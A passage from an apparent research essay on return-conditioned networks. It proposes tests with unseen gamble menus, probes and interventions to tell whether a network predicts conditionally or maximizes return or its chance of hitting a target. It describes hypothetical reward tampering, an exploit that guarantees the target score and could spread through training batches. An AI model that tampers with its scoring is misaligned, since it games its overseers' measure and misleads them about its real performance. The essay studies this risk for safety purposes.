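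Even with the first rule, the delay is short. If each new batch of 10,000 attempts replaces the old one, the exploit accounts for 0.2% of the first new batch, 4% of the second, 80% of the third and all of the fourth. People would have about two batches to notice it. A single attempt in 10,000 has little effect on a real network's training loss, so the network might take longer to switch, or it might generalize from that one example and switch sooner.

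### A test with unseen gambles

The published gambling experiment used one fixed set of payoffs, so the network could learn how often each option occurred with each return without representing what the options pay. A more demanding experiment, which is only a proposal, would include the payoffs in the input.

In each training attempt, the network would see a menu of three options that lists every possible payoff and its probability. The payoffs would change from one attempt to the next and cover a wide range. A random policy would pick each option a third of the time, and the network would learn to predict the choice from the menu and the return. Researchers would then test it on menus that it had never seen, such as this one:

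- The safe option always pays 1.
- The small gamble pays 1 or $x$, with equal probability.
- The large gamble pays 5 or −15, with equal probability.

The target is 1. As in the original gambling example, the conditional distribution puts one third on the small gamble for any $x$ other than 1. Two kinds of maximizer would behave differently, and the table shows how often each would choose the small gamble.

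| Value of $x$ | Conditional distribution | Maximizer of expected return | Maximizer of the chance of getting exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| −600 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 33% | 100% | 0% |

The row with $x = 9$ is necessary because researchers can't tell the two maximizers apart when the other payoff is a loss. They should also check how often the network chooses the large gamble. A network that ignores its target would choose each gamble a third of the time, whereas the conditional distribution gives the small gamble a probability of one third and the large gamble a probability of zero.

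Another check is to have the random policy choose the first option on the menu half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The conditional distribution then puts 50% on the small gamble when it comes first and 20% when the safe option comes first, whereas the order wouldn't affect a maximizer's choice.

If the network put about 33% on the small gamble in every row, its outputs would follow the conditional distribution even for payoffs it had never seen. This is the most likely result as long as the new menus resemble the training menus, because it gives the lowest prediction loss. It would be evidence against both kinds of maximizing in the outputs, but would provide little evidence about how the network produces them. The network might only check which payoffs equal the target and weight them by their probabilities, or it might also calculate every option's expected return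 and not use it. An agent that cared only about minimizing its prediction error would also put about 33% on the small gamble.

If the network's choices instead matched the expected-return column, it would be giving up predictive accuracy to choose the better action. That would be surprising, and it would show that training on conditional prediction can generalize to maximizing. It still wouldn't prove that the network compares expected returns, because a rule of thumb about large losses and large gains would give the same answers on these three menus. More varied menus could rule out such shortcuts one at a time.

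Zeros in every row would suggest that the network maximizes its chance of hitting the target, which would be worrying for safety. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 tampers with the scoring and so guarantees the target, while only 5% of all attempts reach it. A conditional model would tamper in 0.2% of its attempts, but an agent that maximized its chance of hitting the target would tamper every time.

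Researchers could also condition the model on a target return that no option on the menu can produce. This would directly measure how the network generalizes beyond its data, which existing theory leaves open. The result could not confirm or refute the mathematics, because the conditional distribution is undefined for such a target.

Researchers would have to examine the network's internals to learn how it chooses. They could use probes to test whether it represents each option's expected return or only each option's chance of returning the target. The conditional distribution requires only the latter. Because the network might represent expected returns without using them, researchers would also have to alter that representation and see whether the choice changes. If raising an option's internal expected return made the network choose it more often, while its chance of returning the target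 stayed the same, the network would be using expected returns to choose.

A single gamble can't reveal planning, because it has no later steps to plan for. A better test would use a task like the warehouse with moving parcels, with a network trained on a log from drivers of varying skill and tested on maps where simple rules of thumb give the wrong first turn. If the network still chose the right first turn, researchers could change its internal representation of a distant parcel and check whether the first turn changed too. They could then repeat the test with a low target. If the network now used the same internal signals about the best route to avoid that route, much as MemoryDT walks to the wrong object when its target is 0, it would be planning in order to predict, not to collect parcels.
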